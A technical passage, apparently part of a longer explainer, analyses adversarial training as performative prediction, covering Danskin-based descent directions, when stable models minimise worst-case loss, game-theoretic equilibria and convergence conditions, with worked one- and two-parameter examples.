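At θ = (0, 0), both losses are zero, and the gradients are (1, 2) under option A and (1, −2) under option B. If the attack returns A, a step of size η leads to (−η, −2η). The loss under A falls to −5η, but the loss under B rises to 3η, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 3η for every positive η. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), leads to (−η, 0), where both losses are −η.

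*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes the inference with a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

Near-ties cause similar trouble, so the problem matters even if exact ties are rare. Suppose the two-parameter model starts at (0, 0.01) instead. Option A is now the unique maximiser, so the trainer has the true gradient, and a small enough step will lower the worst-case loss. But the step must be below about 0.013, and a step of 0.1 raises the worst-case loss from 0.02 to 0.28.

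Near-ties also seem to be common in neural networks. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found altered images with similar losses that lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, so the most damaging change may be only slightly worse than very different ones. How much harm this does depends on whether these changes pull the parameters in conflicting directions. Mądry and colleagues compared the images but not the parameter gradients, so their result doesn't settle this.

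Random starting points in the attack may help. If PGD returns options A and B equally often across a large batch of similar examples, the average gradient is (1, 0), and the step lowers the maximum. But if it returns A nine times out of ten, the average is (1, 1.6), and the step still raises the maximum.

### Does a corrected direction work better?

Latorre and colleagues propose an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), based on a correct reading of the theorem. The steepest descent direction at a tie is opposite to the shortest weighted average of the tied gradients. In the two-parameter model, that average is (1, 0).

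Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on CIFAR-10 and found that the results depended on the type of network. On networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values using averages over the batch), DDi made robustness rise faster early in training and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and so has a kink. They say that current theory can't explain this. The counterexample settles the mathematical point, but the experiments don't establish that bad directions at ties are what limits adversarial training in practice.

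A later study of text classifiers is a reason for more caution. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that DDi produced models with almost 100% confidence in nearly every prediction. They traced this to gradient normalisation, a side feature of the algorithm. Extreme confidence hides the small changes in probability that guide an attack's search, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

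Their results on a set of film reviews, under an attack that replaces words, make the problem plain:

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 17.8% |
| PGD training | 19.9% |
| DDi | 56.5% |
| PGD training with normalised gradients | 58.0% |
| Ordinary training, confidence scaled up afterwards | 54.4% |

Scaling up a model's confidence does not change which class it predicts, so the last model is exactly as easy to fool as the first, and its extra 37 percentage points are not a real gain. Once PGD training also used normalised gradients, DDi had no advantage over it. Raina and colleagues found that most of the apparent gains disappeared when they corrected the models' confidence before attacking. They did not retest the image networks, so the CIFAR-10 results may be sound, but it would be worth checking them for the same effect before relying on them.

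### Why training can converge even when steps go uphill

A step that raises the worst-case loss can still bring the model closer to the best one. In the two-parameter model with η = 0.1, the first step raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.3. The attacker now prefers option B, so the next step moves against the gradient (1, −2) and reaches (−0.2, 0), where the worst-case loss is −0.2. After the next two steps, it is 0.1 and then −0.4. The loss falls over each pair of steps because the movements along θ₂ cancel out while those along θ₁ add up.

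For convex losses this is a general result. Suppose that g is convex in θ for every permitted δ, as it is for the usual losses with a linear model. Let v be the gradient at any maximiser δ\*, tied or not. For any other parameters θ′,

M(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ\*) ≥ g(θ, δ\*) + vᵀ(θ′ − θ) = M(θ) + vᵀ(θ′ − θ)

The first inequality holds because M is the maximum, and the second because a convex function lies above its tangents. A vector v with this property is called a subgradient of M. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the same fact to solve a small robust-learning problem by hand, because a convex function is at its minimum exactly where zero is a subgradient.

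Now let θ° be the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Setting θ′ = θ° and expanding the square gives, for a step of size η,

‖θ_new − θ°‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ°‖² − 2η(M(θ) − M(θ°)) + η²‖v‖²

The middle term pulls the model toward θ°, and for small η it outweighs the last term. So every small enough step reduces the *distance* to the best model, even when it raises the loss.

Adding ½‖θ‖² to both losses in the two-parameter model puts the minimum of the worst-case loss at (−1, 0). From (0, 0), a step of 0.1 against (1, 2) raises that loss from 0 to 0.325 but cuts the distance to the minimum from 1 to 0.92. If the step size stays at 0.1, training eventually jumps back and forth across the line where the two losses are equal, with a worst-case loss about 0.22 above the minimum. At a step size of 0.01, the excess is about 0.02. To remove it entirely, the trainer has to shrink the step sizes toward zero,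 but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that training can't stall on the way. If the gradients are bounded, the lowest worst-case loss reached so far then converges to the minimum.

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so this guarantee does not apply, and the remaining evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD examples fell fairly steadily during training, and on CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the step size. Jumping back and forth across ties would produce such drops, but so would the random noise of small batches, as it does in ordinary training.

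## Is a performatively stable model a robust one, and the reverse?

If the attack is exact, a performatively stable model has the lowest worst-case loss of all the models the trainer could choose. The proof needs only two inequalities and holds for neural networks as well as linear models. Conversely, a model with the lowest worst-case loss is stable if the loss is convex in the parameters and the attacker breaks ties in a suitable way, but otherwise it may not be. "Robust" here means only that the worst-case loss is as low as possible, so a robust model can still misclassify every attacked input.

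### Why stability implies the lowest worst-case loss

Let M(θ) now be the worst-case loss of θ averaged over all the data. If the attack is exact, the data that θ induces are the worst permitted data for θ, so M(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). Let θₛ be a stable model and φ any other model. Then

M(φ) ≥ DPR(θₛ, φ) ≥ DPR(θₛ, θₛ) = M(θₛ)

The first inequality holds because the changes that maximize θₛ's loss are within the attack radius, so φ's loss under them can't exceed its worst-case loss. The second is the definition of stability. So no model has a lower worst-case loss than θₛ.

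The argument holds without a convex loss, a smooth attack or a small sensitivity, and regardless of how the attacker breaks ties. It doesn't establish whether a stable model exists or whether training would reach it. "Lowest" means lowest among the available models, so if all of them are bad, the stable one is too.

Performative prediction has no such guarantee in general. In the coin example the stable model was not optimal, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to earlier work with cases where stable models have the *highest* performative risk. They ask what structure a distribution map needs for stable models to be optimal as well. The proof above supplies one sufficient condition, the same inequality that made the omitted term vanish:

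DPR(φ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for all θ and φ

An exact attack meets this condition by design.

With an exact attack, performative risk equals worst-case loss, so the model with the lowest worst-case loss is by definition the performatively *optimal* one. Robustness therefore corresponds directly to optimality, although the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues compares it with stability. Stability is relevant because it guarantees optimality when the attack is exact.

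This lets an adversarial trainer confirm that a model is optimal, which is normally hard. The trainer can attack the current model once, freeze the altered data, and look for a model that has a lower loss on them. If there is none, the current model has the lowest worst-case loss, and the trainer has confirmed this without attacking any other model.

### Nearly stable models and nearly exact attacks

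Some losses have no exactly stable model. Suppose the one-parameter example, with m = 1 and r = 0.5, used cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For positive θ, the worst-case loss would be ln(1 + e^(−θ/2)). This is 0.313 at θ = 2 and 0.007 at θ = 10, and it keeps falling toward zero as θ grows. Retraining could always lower the loss further, so no finite θ is stable.

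Farina and Perdomo therefore also define approximate stability. A model is stable to within a if no other model beats it by more than a on the data it induces:

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, φ) + a for every φ

(They write ε for this slack.) The attack can fall short as well. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack and convergence of adversarial training* (2023) allows for this by requiring only that the attacker come within a set slack of the highest loss. Let b be that slack for the model in question:

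M(θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) + b

Putting the two together gives, for every φ,

M(θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) + b ≤ DPR(θ, φ) + a + b ≤ M(φ) + a + b

So the worst-case loss of θ is within a + b of the minimum. The last step requires only that the attack stay within the radius. The attack has to be strong against θ itself, but its strength against other models doesn't matter.

Training against the attack proportional to the gradient settled at θ ≈ 0.667, which is exactly stable for that attack, so a = 0. At this θ, the attack moves each input by 0.333, although r = 0.5 would permit more. The loss on the attacked data is −0.222 and the true worst-case loss is −0.111, so b = 0.111. The true worst-case loss is only 0.014 above its minimum of −0.125, so the bound is loose in this case.

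This bound can't be improved in general. Suppose a second model has zero loss under every permitted change, while θ has a loss of a under the change that the attack finds and a + b under one that it misses. Then θ is stable to within a, and its worst-case loss is exactly a + b above the minimum.

The slack a is easier to measure than the slack b. The trainer can estimate a by fitting a new model to the frozen attacked data, which is an ordinary learning problem. A stronger attack can show that b is large, but failing to find one doesn't show that b is small. For neural networks, b may well be larger than a.

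### Is the model with the lowest worst-case loss stable?

Let θ° be a model with the lowest worst-case loss, and suppose that the loss is convex in the parameters for every permitted change to the inputs. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses Danskin's theorem to show that the worst-case loss is then convex too, and strongly convex if the original loss is. (A strongly convex function curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, so it has at most one minimum.)

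By the version of the theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, when several changes tie, the subgradients of the worst-case loss are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied changes. Zero is a subgradient at a minimum, so some weighting of the tied changes must have an average gradient of zero. If the attacker chooses among the ties at random with those weights, DPR(θ°, φ) is a convex function of φ whose slope at φ = θ° is zero. So θ° is the best model for the data it induces, which makes it stable. (If θ° is on the edge of the allowed set of parameters, the condition is slightly different but the conclusion is the same.) If every input has a single most damaging change, θ° is stable without any randomization by the attacker.

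The attack's choice between tied options matters in the two-parameter model, where the loss is θ₁ + 2θ₂ under option A and θ₁ − 2θ₂ under option B. With ½‖θ‖² added to both, the worst-case loss is lowest at (−1, 0), where the options tie. Retraining from that point moves to (−1, −2) if the attack always returns A there, and to (−1, 2) if it always returns B. The point (−1, 0) is stable only if the attack returns an even mixture of the two.

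Real attacks aren't designed to produce the weights needed for stability. In the one-parameter example with m = 0.5 and r = 1, the attacker can push every input past zero. The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input and all permitted changes give the same loss. This model is stable only if the attacked inputs, each multiplied by its label, average zero. An attacker could arrange this by moving every input to exactly zero. But the loss has zero gradient with respect to the input at θ = 0, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the inputs unchanged, and PGD with a uniformly random start scatters them evenly around their original positions. Retraining on either set of data gives θ = 0.5, and full retraining can then cycle.

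Without convexity, even the best choice among ties may not help. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example with points on a line. Half the points are at 0 with label −1, and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with label +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels only points to the left of −½ as +1, and the other labels only points to the right of ½ as +1. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered points and, under attack, all of them.

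Suppose the trainer must pick one of these two classifiers and the loss is the error rate. Both have a worst-case loss of 1, so 1 is the lowest possible. To fool the first classifier, the attacker has to move the points at 0 to −½ or beyond, where the second classifier gets them right. The second classifier's error on these data is therefore at most ½, so the first is not stable. By symmetry, the second is not stable either, however the attacker breaks ties.

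Meunier and colleagues use the example to argue for randomisation. If a coin toss that the attacker can't see picks the classifier, an attack on the points at 0 works only half the time, and the error falls to ¾. A simpler remedy, a classifier that always outputs −1, does better here, with a worst-case error of ½. It is also stable if the attacker moves every point labelled +1 to 0, where the two classes are indistinguishable. So the reverse implication failed because the trainer had too few models to choose from.

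### When the gradient is merely zero

Repeated gradient descent can stop at any model whose gradient on its own attacked data is zero. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) calls this property first-order stability, and it is generally weaker than full stability. The two are equivalent for a convex loss, so a zero gradient under an exact attack then guarantees the lowest worst-case loss. For other losses, the paper describes first-order stability as a local relaxation.

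Even without convexity, Danskin's formula implies that the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction h is at least hᵀv, where v is the average gradient on the attacked data. If v = 0, the slope is not negative in any direction, even when several attacks maximize the loss. The worst-case loss may still curve downward.

This happens if we replace θ in the one-parameter example with a product of two parameters, uv, as in a tiny two-layer network. With m = 1 and r = 0.5, the gradient at u = v = 0 is zero whatever the attacker does, so training that starts there stays there. That point isn't even a local minimum of the worst-case loss, which is 0 there, about −0.005 at u = v = 0.1, and −0.125 wherever uv = 0.5.

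A more informative condition lies between the two, namely that no model within some distance of θ does better on the data that θ induces. The two inequalities then still hold for every φ within that distance, so θ is a local minimum of the worst-case loss. Training a neural network usually can't guarantee more than this, and a zero gradient alone doesn't guarantee even this.

A zero gradient is even less informative when the attack is weak. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where the attack fails to find the most damaging perturbation and returns one where the gradient is zero. Gradient descent then stops, although an optimal attack would have given it a useful direction.

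### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Game theory has names for both kinds of solution. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and responds. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has made the best choice given how the follower will respond. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification, where an institution moves first and applicants respond, the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the performatively optimal models. Anagnostides and colleagues add that stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, because a stable model is the best one for the current data, without accounting for how the data would shift if the model changed.

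In adversarial training, the trainer chooses the parameters and the attacker chooses the altered data. If θₛ is stable and the attack is exact, the trainer can't reduce the loss on the current data and the attacker can't raise the loss of the current model, so θₛ and the altered data form a Nash equilibrium.

In most games, committing first can be an advantage, because the follower may respond in a way that helps the leader. The bank in the coin example gained by moving away from the stable model because its applicants became easier to predict. But *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives a setting, logistic regression with people who want higher scores, where both the institution and the people do better if the people lead.

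That can't happen in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose the trainer moves from θₛ to φ. The loss on the old data doesn't fall, because θₛ was the best model for those data. The attacker then adapts to φ, which can't lower the loss either. These two steps are the inequalities of the proof, and they show that every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, whichever player leads.

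The reverse depends on whether the order of play matters. In any zero-sum game,

max over data of (min over θ of the loss) ≤ min over θ of (max over data of the loss)

The attacker commits first on the left, and the trainer commits first on the right. Zrnic and colleagues note that the two sides are equal exactly when a Nash equilibrium exists. Then any model with the lowest worst-case loss forms a Nash equilibrium with any data that is optimal for an attacker who commits first. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states more broadly that every Stackelberg equilibrium is then a saddle point, which in a zero-sum game means a Nash equilibrium, but this holds only if the follower breaks ties suitably. In the one-parameter example with m = 0.5 and r = 1, both sides are 0, and θ = 0 with unaltered inputs is a Stackelberg equilibrium, but retraining on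 those inputs moves θ to 0.5.

The right-hand side is 1 when only the first two classifiers of Meunier and colleagues are available. The left-hand side is ¾, which the attacker achieves by moving half of the points at 0 in each direction and all the other points to 0. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) has a similar example with two choices for each player. The player minimizing the loss gets 0 by moving first and a negative loss by moving second, and both players choose at random in the only Nash equilibrium. So the solution of a zero-sum min-max problem need not be a Nash equilibrium, although *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack and convergence of adversarial training* treats it as one without further conditions.

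Several papers prove that the two sides are equal when the trainer can use any classifier, not just one of a fixed parametric form. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves this and also shows that a Nash equilibrium exists. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) proves the equality for both the error rate and the smooth losses that trainers use in its place, and concludes that the player who chooses first has no advantage.

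*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) also proves that an attacker who must choose the altered data before seeing the classifier has a best choice. On those data, no classifier can have a loss below the lowest worst-case loss that any classifier can achieve, which helps to explain why attacks made against one model often fool others. A classifier with the lowest worst-case loss is therefore performatively stable if the attacker responds to it with those data.

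Neural networks of a fixed size are only some of the possible classifiers. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) describes proving a similar theorem for them alone as a challenging problem, for which the known approach gives only approximate equality. Meunier and colleagues instead let the trainer choose at random among classifiers. The two sides are then always equal for a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, as the error rate usually does. But the resulting equilibrium is a mixture of classifiers, and the individual networks in it need not be stable.

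*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) studies a smaller game, in which some features of the data are robust and others are open to attack. Alternating between the best attack and the best model may never converge, but the game does have a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium gives the same classifier, which puts no weight on the non-robust features.

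The term "Nash equilibrium" can mislead in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022), where several institutions deploy models that affect each other's data. Only the institutions count as players, and the equilibrium takes into account how the data respond to each institution's model. With a single institution, the Nash equilibrium is therefore the performatively optimal model, which the paper contrasts with the stable one.

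### Low loss is not the same as high accuracy

Everything so far concerns the worst-case loss, but people who use a robust model mostly care about its robust accuracy. The one-parameter example separates the two:

| m | r | θ | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Robust accuracy | Worst-case loss | Retraining gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | −0.125 | 0.5 |
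| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.375 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0, if ties fall the right way |

With m = 1 and r = 0.5, the attacker can only move each input halfway to zero, so every positive θ classifies all the attacked inputs correctly, but only θ = 0.5 is stable. The model with θ = 2 is just as accurate, but the penalty θ²/2 makes its loss higher, so retraining moves θ away from 2.

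With m = 0.5 and r = 1, no model classifies any attacked input correctly. The model θ = 0 has the lowest worst-case loss, but it gives every input a score of zero and so classifies nothing. Moving from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0 would eliminate all accuracy on unaltered inputs without improving robust accuracy.

The loss in this example is artificial, but cross-entropy can also be lower for the less robust model. Suppose that, under the worst attack, one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.01 on the rest. A second model gives it 0.45 on every input. With two classes, the first model has a robust accuracy of 50% and a worst-case loss of about 2.36, while the second has a robust accuracy of zero and a loss of about 0.80. If these are the only two models available, and their probabilities are the same under every permitted change, the second is stable.

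A low enough cross-entropy does guarantee accuracy. A misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693, because the correct label gets a probability of at most one half. The share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified is therefore at most M(θ)/0.693. A worst-case loss of 0.07 guarantees a robust accuracy of about 90%, but the bound gives no guarantee once the loss is above 0.693. Stability shows that the loss can't go lower, but the loss may still be too high to guarantee robust accuracy.

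The proof works for any loss, including the error rate. If the trainer and the exact attacker both use the error rate, a stable model has the highest robust accuracy available, and θ = 2 in the first row of the table becomes stable. But the error rate is flat almost everywhere and so has no useful gradient, which is why trainers use a smooth loss instead.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) criticises the standard zero-sum approach because algorithms based on it have not produced enough robustness and suffer from robust overfitting, where robustness on new data gets worse as training goes on. It recommends a game in which the trainer and the attacker have different objectives. That may be better for accuracy, but the attacker would no longer be maximising the trainer's loss, so the last step of the proof, DPR(θₛ, θₛ) = M(θₛ),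 would not be guaranteed. A stable model could then have a higher worst-case loss than some other model, as in performative prediction generally.

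## When is repeated retraining guaranteed to settle, and do adversarial attacks meet the conditions?

Full retraining is guaranteed to settle when the loss curves upward strongly enough and the data change little enough in response to the model. On a linear model, an attacker with a hard size limit violates the second condition, because a tiny change in θ near zero can reverse the attack. An attacker who is penalised for larger changes, rather than strictly limited, responds more smoothly and sometimes meets it. Gradient steps can converge without this condition. If the loss is convex and the attacker maximises it exactly, small enough steps converge however sharply the attack changes with the model.

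### The contraction theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on the sensitivity ε and on two properties of the loss. The loss is γ-strongly convex if, for every data point z and all parameters θ and φ,

ℓ(z; φ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)ᵀ(φ − θ) + (γ/2)‖φ − θ‖²

so γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upward. The loss is β-jointly smooth if its gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) changes by at most β per unit change in θ, and also by at most β per unit change in z.

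Write G(θ) for the model that full retraining returns when θ is in use. The theorem is that

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖, with ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, a round of retraining brings any two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Ten rounds cut that distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value when ρ = 0.5, but the same reduction can take almost 700 rounds when ρ = 0.99.

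The proof compares the two retrained models, G(θ) and G(φ). Ignoring limits on the parameters, it goes like this:

1. G(φ) is the best model for D(φ), so the average gradient at G(φ) on those data is zero.
2. Now replace D(φ) with D(θ). The data move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit moved. The average gradient at G(φ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖ on the new data.
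3. The best model for the new data is G(θ). By strong convexity, the gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance from there. So G(φ) can be at most εβ‖θ − φ‖/γ away from G(θ).

In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so ρ = ε = 0.2, and each round of full retraining did cut the distance to the stable model by a factor of five.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. The need for strong convexity is surprising, since ordinary convexity is enough on fixed data. Take the loss βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and let the model induce the outcome y = εθ. If θ is even slightly positive, so is y, and retraining minimizes the loss by choosing θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round chooses θ = 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. The threshold for ρ can't be relaxed either. Anagnostides and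 colleagues give an example with the loss ½(θ − z)² and data at z = −θ, which has ρ = 1. Retraining alternates between θ and −θ and never reaches the stable model at 0.

For repeated gradient descent, Perdomo and colleagues require a step size η of at most 2/(β + γ) and

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ))

With β = γ = 1 and η = 0.1, this means ε < 0.43, whereas full retraining tolerates anything below 1. It would be odd if small, cautious steps really were the more fragile method, and a different argument shows that they aren't. Let F(θ) be the average gradient that the update uses, E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] with z ∼ D(θ). Then

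(F(θ) − F(φ))ᵀ(θ − φ) ≥ (γ − εβ)‖θ − φ‖²

because strong convexity contributes at least γ on fixed data and the shift in the data takes away at most εβ. Suppose that the left-hand side is at least k‖θ − φ‖² for some positive k, and that F changes by at most K per unit change in θ. A gradient step then multiplies the squared distance between two models by at most

1 − 2ηk + η²K²

which is below 1 if η < 2k/K². So small gradient steps converge whenever ρ < 1. They may also converge when ρ is larger, since all they need is a positive k, and γ − εβ is only the most pessimistic estimate of it.

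These results assume that the learner trains on the whole distribution D(θ). With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to within a distance d of the stable model, but the number of samples needed per round grows like 1/(εd) raised to the power of the data's dimension. Images have hundreds of dimensions or more, so the guarantee is of no practical use for them. An adversarial trainer can avoid the problem by treating the training set as the whole base distribution and attacking every example in it.

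### How sensitive are attacks on linear models?

A linear model scores an input x as θᵀx, and its loss falls as yθᵀx, the score's agreement with the label y, rises. The most damaging change is therefore the permitted δ that lowers yθᵀδ most. Since attacks don't change labels, pairing each altered input with the same input altered against another model gives an upper bound on how far the distribution moves when the model changes.

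If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, as it usually does for images, the attack is

δ = −y · r · sign(θ)

with the sign taken coordinate by coordinate. Only the signs of the parameters matter. As long as no parameter changes sign, the attacked data stay exactly the same, and the sensitivity is zero. When a parameter does cross zero, the corresponding coordinate of every input jumps by 2r. In the one-parameter example with m = 1 and r = 0.5, the model θ = 0.001 induces inputs at 0.5y and the model θ = −0.001 induces inputs at 1.5y. The data move by 1 for a change of 0.002 in θ, a ratio of 500, and the ratio grows without limit for models closer to zero. No finite ε covers this, so the theorem doesn't apply.

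Retraining can settle anyway. From θ = 1 it goes straight to 0.5 and stays there, and from θ = −1 it reaches 0.5 in two rounds, by way of 1.5. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. (If r is larger than m, retraining does cycle.)

The jumps are often close to where training ends up. Suppose the model has many features with means m₁, m₂ and so on, and the loss is −yθᵀx + ‖θ‖²/2. The per-coordinate attack adds r(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …) to this loss, and the best model then gives a weight of exactly zero to every feature whose mean is no larger than r in absolute value. With means of 1 and 0.3 and r = 0.5, for example, the lowest worst-case loss is at θ = (0.5, 0), which puts the second parameter exactly at a jump.

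A Euclidean limit, which restricts the length of δ as a whole, produces a smoother attack:

δ = −y · r · θ/‖θ‖

This attack depends only on the direction of θ, not its length. A small step of length s perpendicular to θ turns it by an angle of about s/‖θ‖, so the altered inputs move by about rs/‖θ‖. The local sensitivity is therefore at most r/‖θ‖. With r = 0.5, this bound is 0.5 when ‖θ‖ = 1 and 5 when ‖θ‖ = 0.1, and it grows without limit as θ approaches zero. A trainer could apply the theorem by keeping θ in a convex region far enough from zero, provided that the region contains a good model.

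The bound is not just a worry on paper. With the same loss and feature means of (1, 0), full retraining replaces θ with

(1, 0) − r · θ/‖θ‖

and the stable model is (1 − r, 0) for any r below 1. The loss has β = γ = 1 for changes to the inputs, so ρ near the stable model is r/(1 − r). At r = 0.25 this is a third, and small errors in the second parameter die out. At r = 0.75 it is 3. Starting from (0.25, 0.01), very close to the stable model, the second parameter goes to −0.03, 0.089 and −0.247 in the next three rounds. Retraining moves away from the model it is supposed to find, even though this attacker is too weak to push either class across to the other side. The switch comes at r = 0.5, half of what the attacker would need for that.

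### An attacker who pays for each change

Replacing the hard limit with a price removes the jump. Let the attacker in the one-parameter example choose any change δ, at a cost of (c/2)δ². The attacker now maximises

−yθ(x + δ) + θ²/2 − (c/2)δ²

and the best choice is δ = −yθ/c, which moves the input to x′ = y(m − θ/c). (The earlier attack in proportion to the gradient is the case c = 2.) The attack fades out smoothly as θ approaches zero, and its sensitivity is 1/c everywhere.

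On these data, the loss of a model φ is −φ(m − θ/c) + φ²/2, so full retraining is

θ → m − θ/c

The stable model is θ = mc/(c + 1), and each round multiplies the distance to it by −1/c. Full retraining converges if c is greater than 1, which is the theorem's condition with ρ = 1/c. At c = 1 it alternates between two models, and below 1 it diverges.

A gradient step is

θ → θ − η((1 + 1/c)θ − m)

which multiplies the distance by 1 − η(1 + 1/c). It converges for *every* positive c, provided that η is below 2c/(c + 1). With m = 1 and a start at θ = 1:

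| c | Stable θ | θ with lowest performative risk | Full retraining goes to | Gradient steps converge for η below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.9, 0.91, 0.909 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.2 | −1, 3, −5 | 0.67 |

Full retraining is a gradient step with η = 1 here, because the loss has a curvature of exactly 1. That step is too long when c is at most 1, so retraining fails. But smaller steps can still converge. With c = 0.5 and η = 0.1, gradient descent goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.66 and 0.562, approaching 0.333. Lowering c makes attacks easier and requires smaller steps. At c = 0.01, η must be below 0.02.

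The theorem doesn't account for this because sensitivity measures how far the data move but not in which direction. Under attack, a larger θ weakens the feature, which lowers θ again. If the reaction had the opposite sign, the inputs would be at y(m + θ/c). The sensitivity would still be 1/c, but a larger θ would strengthen the feature. With c = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent would move θ from 1 to 1.2, 1.42 and 1.66, and no step size would make it settle. A guarantee that uses only ε has to hold for both reactions, so it is too conservative for attacks.

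Smoothing the attack doesn't always help full retraining. With m = 1, the stable model is θ = 0.5 under both a hard limit of r = 0.5 and a penalty of c = 1. Retraining from θ = 1 reaches it in one round under the hard limit, even though the sensitivity is infinite, but never reaches it under the penalty, where the sensitivity is only 1.

More regularisation can make full retraining converge against an attacker penalised for larger perturbations, but it makes the model worse. If the term θ²/2 in the loss becomes 2θ², retraining at c = 0.5 converges, because each round multiplies the distance from the stable θ by −0.5 instead of −2. The change also lowers the stable θ from 0.333 to 0.167. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularisation just to bring ρ below 1 can remove the meaningful equilibria. If the attacker instead has a hard limit on perturbation size, more regularisation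 wouldn't bring ρ below 1, because the attack still jumps at θ = 0.

As with the proportional attack, the stable model minimises the worst-case loss *net of the attacker's cost*, which for any price c is

max over δ of [loss − (c/2)δ²] = −mθ + ½(1 + 1/c)θ²

The trainer and attacker play a zero-sum game over this net loss, so the earlier proof about stable models applies. The performative risk doesn't subtract the cost. It equals −mθ + (½ + 1/c)θ² and is lowest at θ = mc/(c + 2), which is always closer to zero than the stable model.

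Perdomo and colleagues show that, for a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data. In the one-parameter example with θ between 0 and 1, L is 1 and the bound is 2/c. At c = 10 the bound is 0.2, while the actual gap is 0.076. For an exact attack with a hard limit, the bound is infinite even though a stable model is always optimal. Low sensitivity is therefore one reason a stable model can be nearly optimal, and a zero-sum attack is a separate reason.

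### A method for two reactions at once

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, put a priced attacker inside performative prediction. Their learner is a lender whose applicants react to its model, and who sees only a limited sample of them. The attacker is a mathematical device to guard against an unrepresentative sample. In each round, the learner

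1. collects data induced by the current model,
2. moves each data point to wherever the loss minus a price for the move is highest, and
3. holds the moved points fixed and either retrains fully or takes one gradient step.

The attacker's penalty is λ times the squared distance, and Wang and colleagues allow λ to depend on the model. They assume λ is large enough to make the attacker's objective strongly concave, so the attacker has a single best move that changes smoothly with θ. They use a Lipschitz bound on that change in place of the attack's sensitivity.

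Full retraining provably converges if a certain rate is below 1. This rate is the sum of a part for the applicants' reaction and a part for the attack's. When applicants don't react and the penalty is constant at λ = c/2, the rate in the one-parameter example is 1/c, which matches the direct calculation.

The condition for gradient steps restricts only the applicants' reaction. If the applicants react weakly enough, a small enough step converges however strongly the attack reacts. In the one-parameter example without applicants' reactions, the theorem allows η up to 2/(1 + 1/c)². At c = 0.5 this is 0.22, about a third of the true limit, but the theorem still guarantees that a small enough step converges for every positive c.

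Wang and colleagues also allow for an attack that misses the best move by a small distance. Training then ends near the stable model instead of at it. For full retraining in the one-parameter example with c = 2, an error of up to 0.01 in each attacked input could leave θ up to 0.02 from its stable value.

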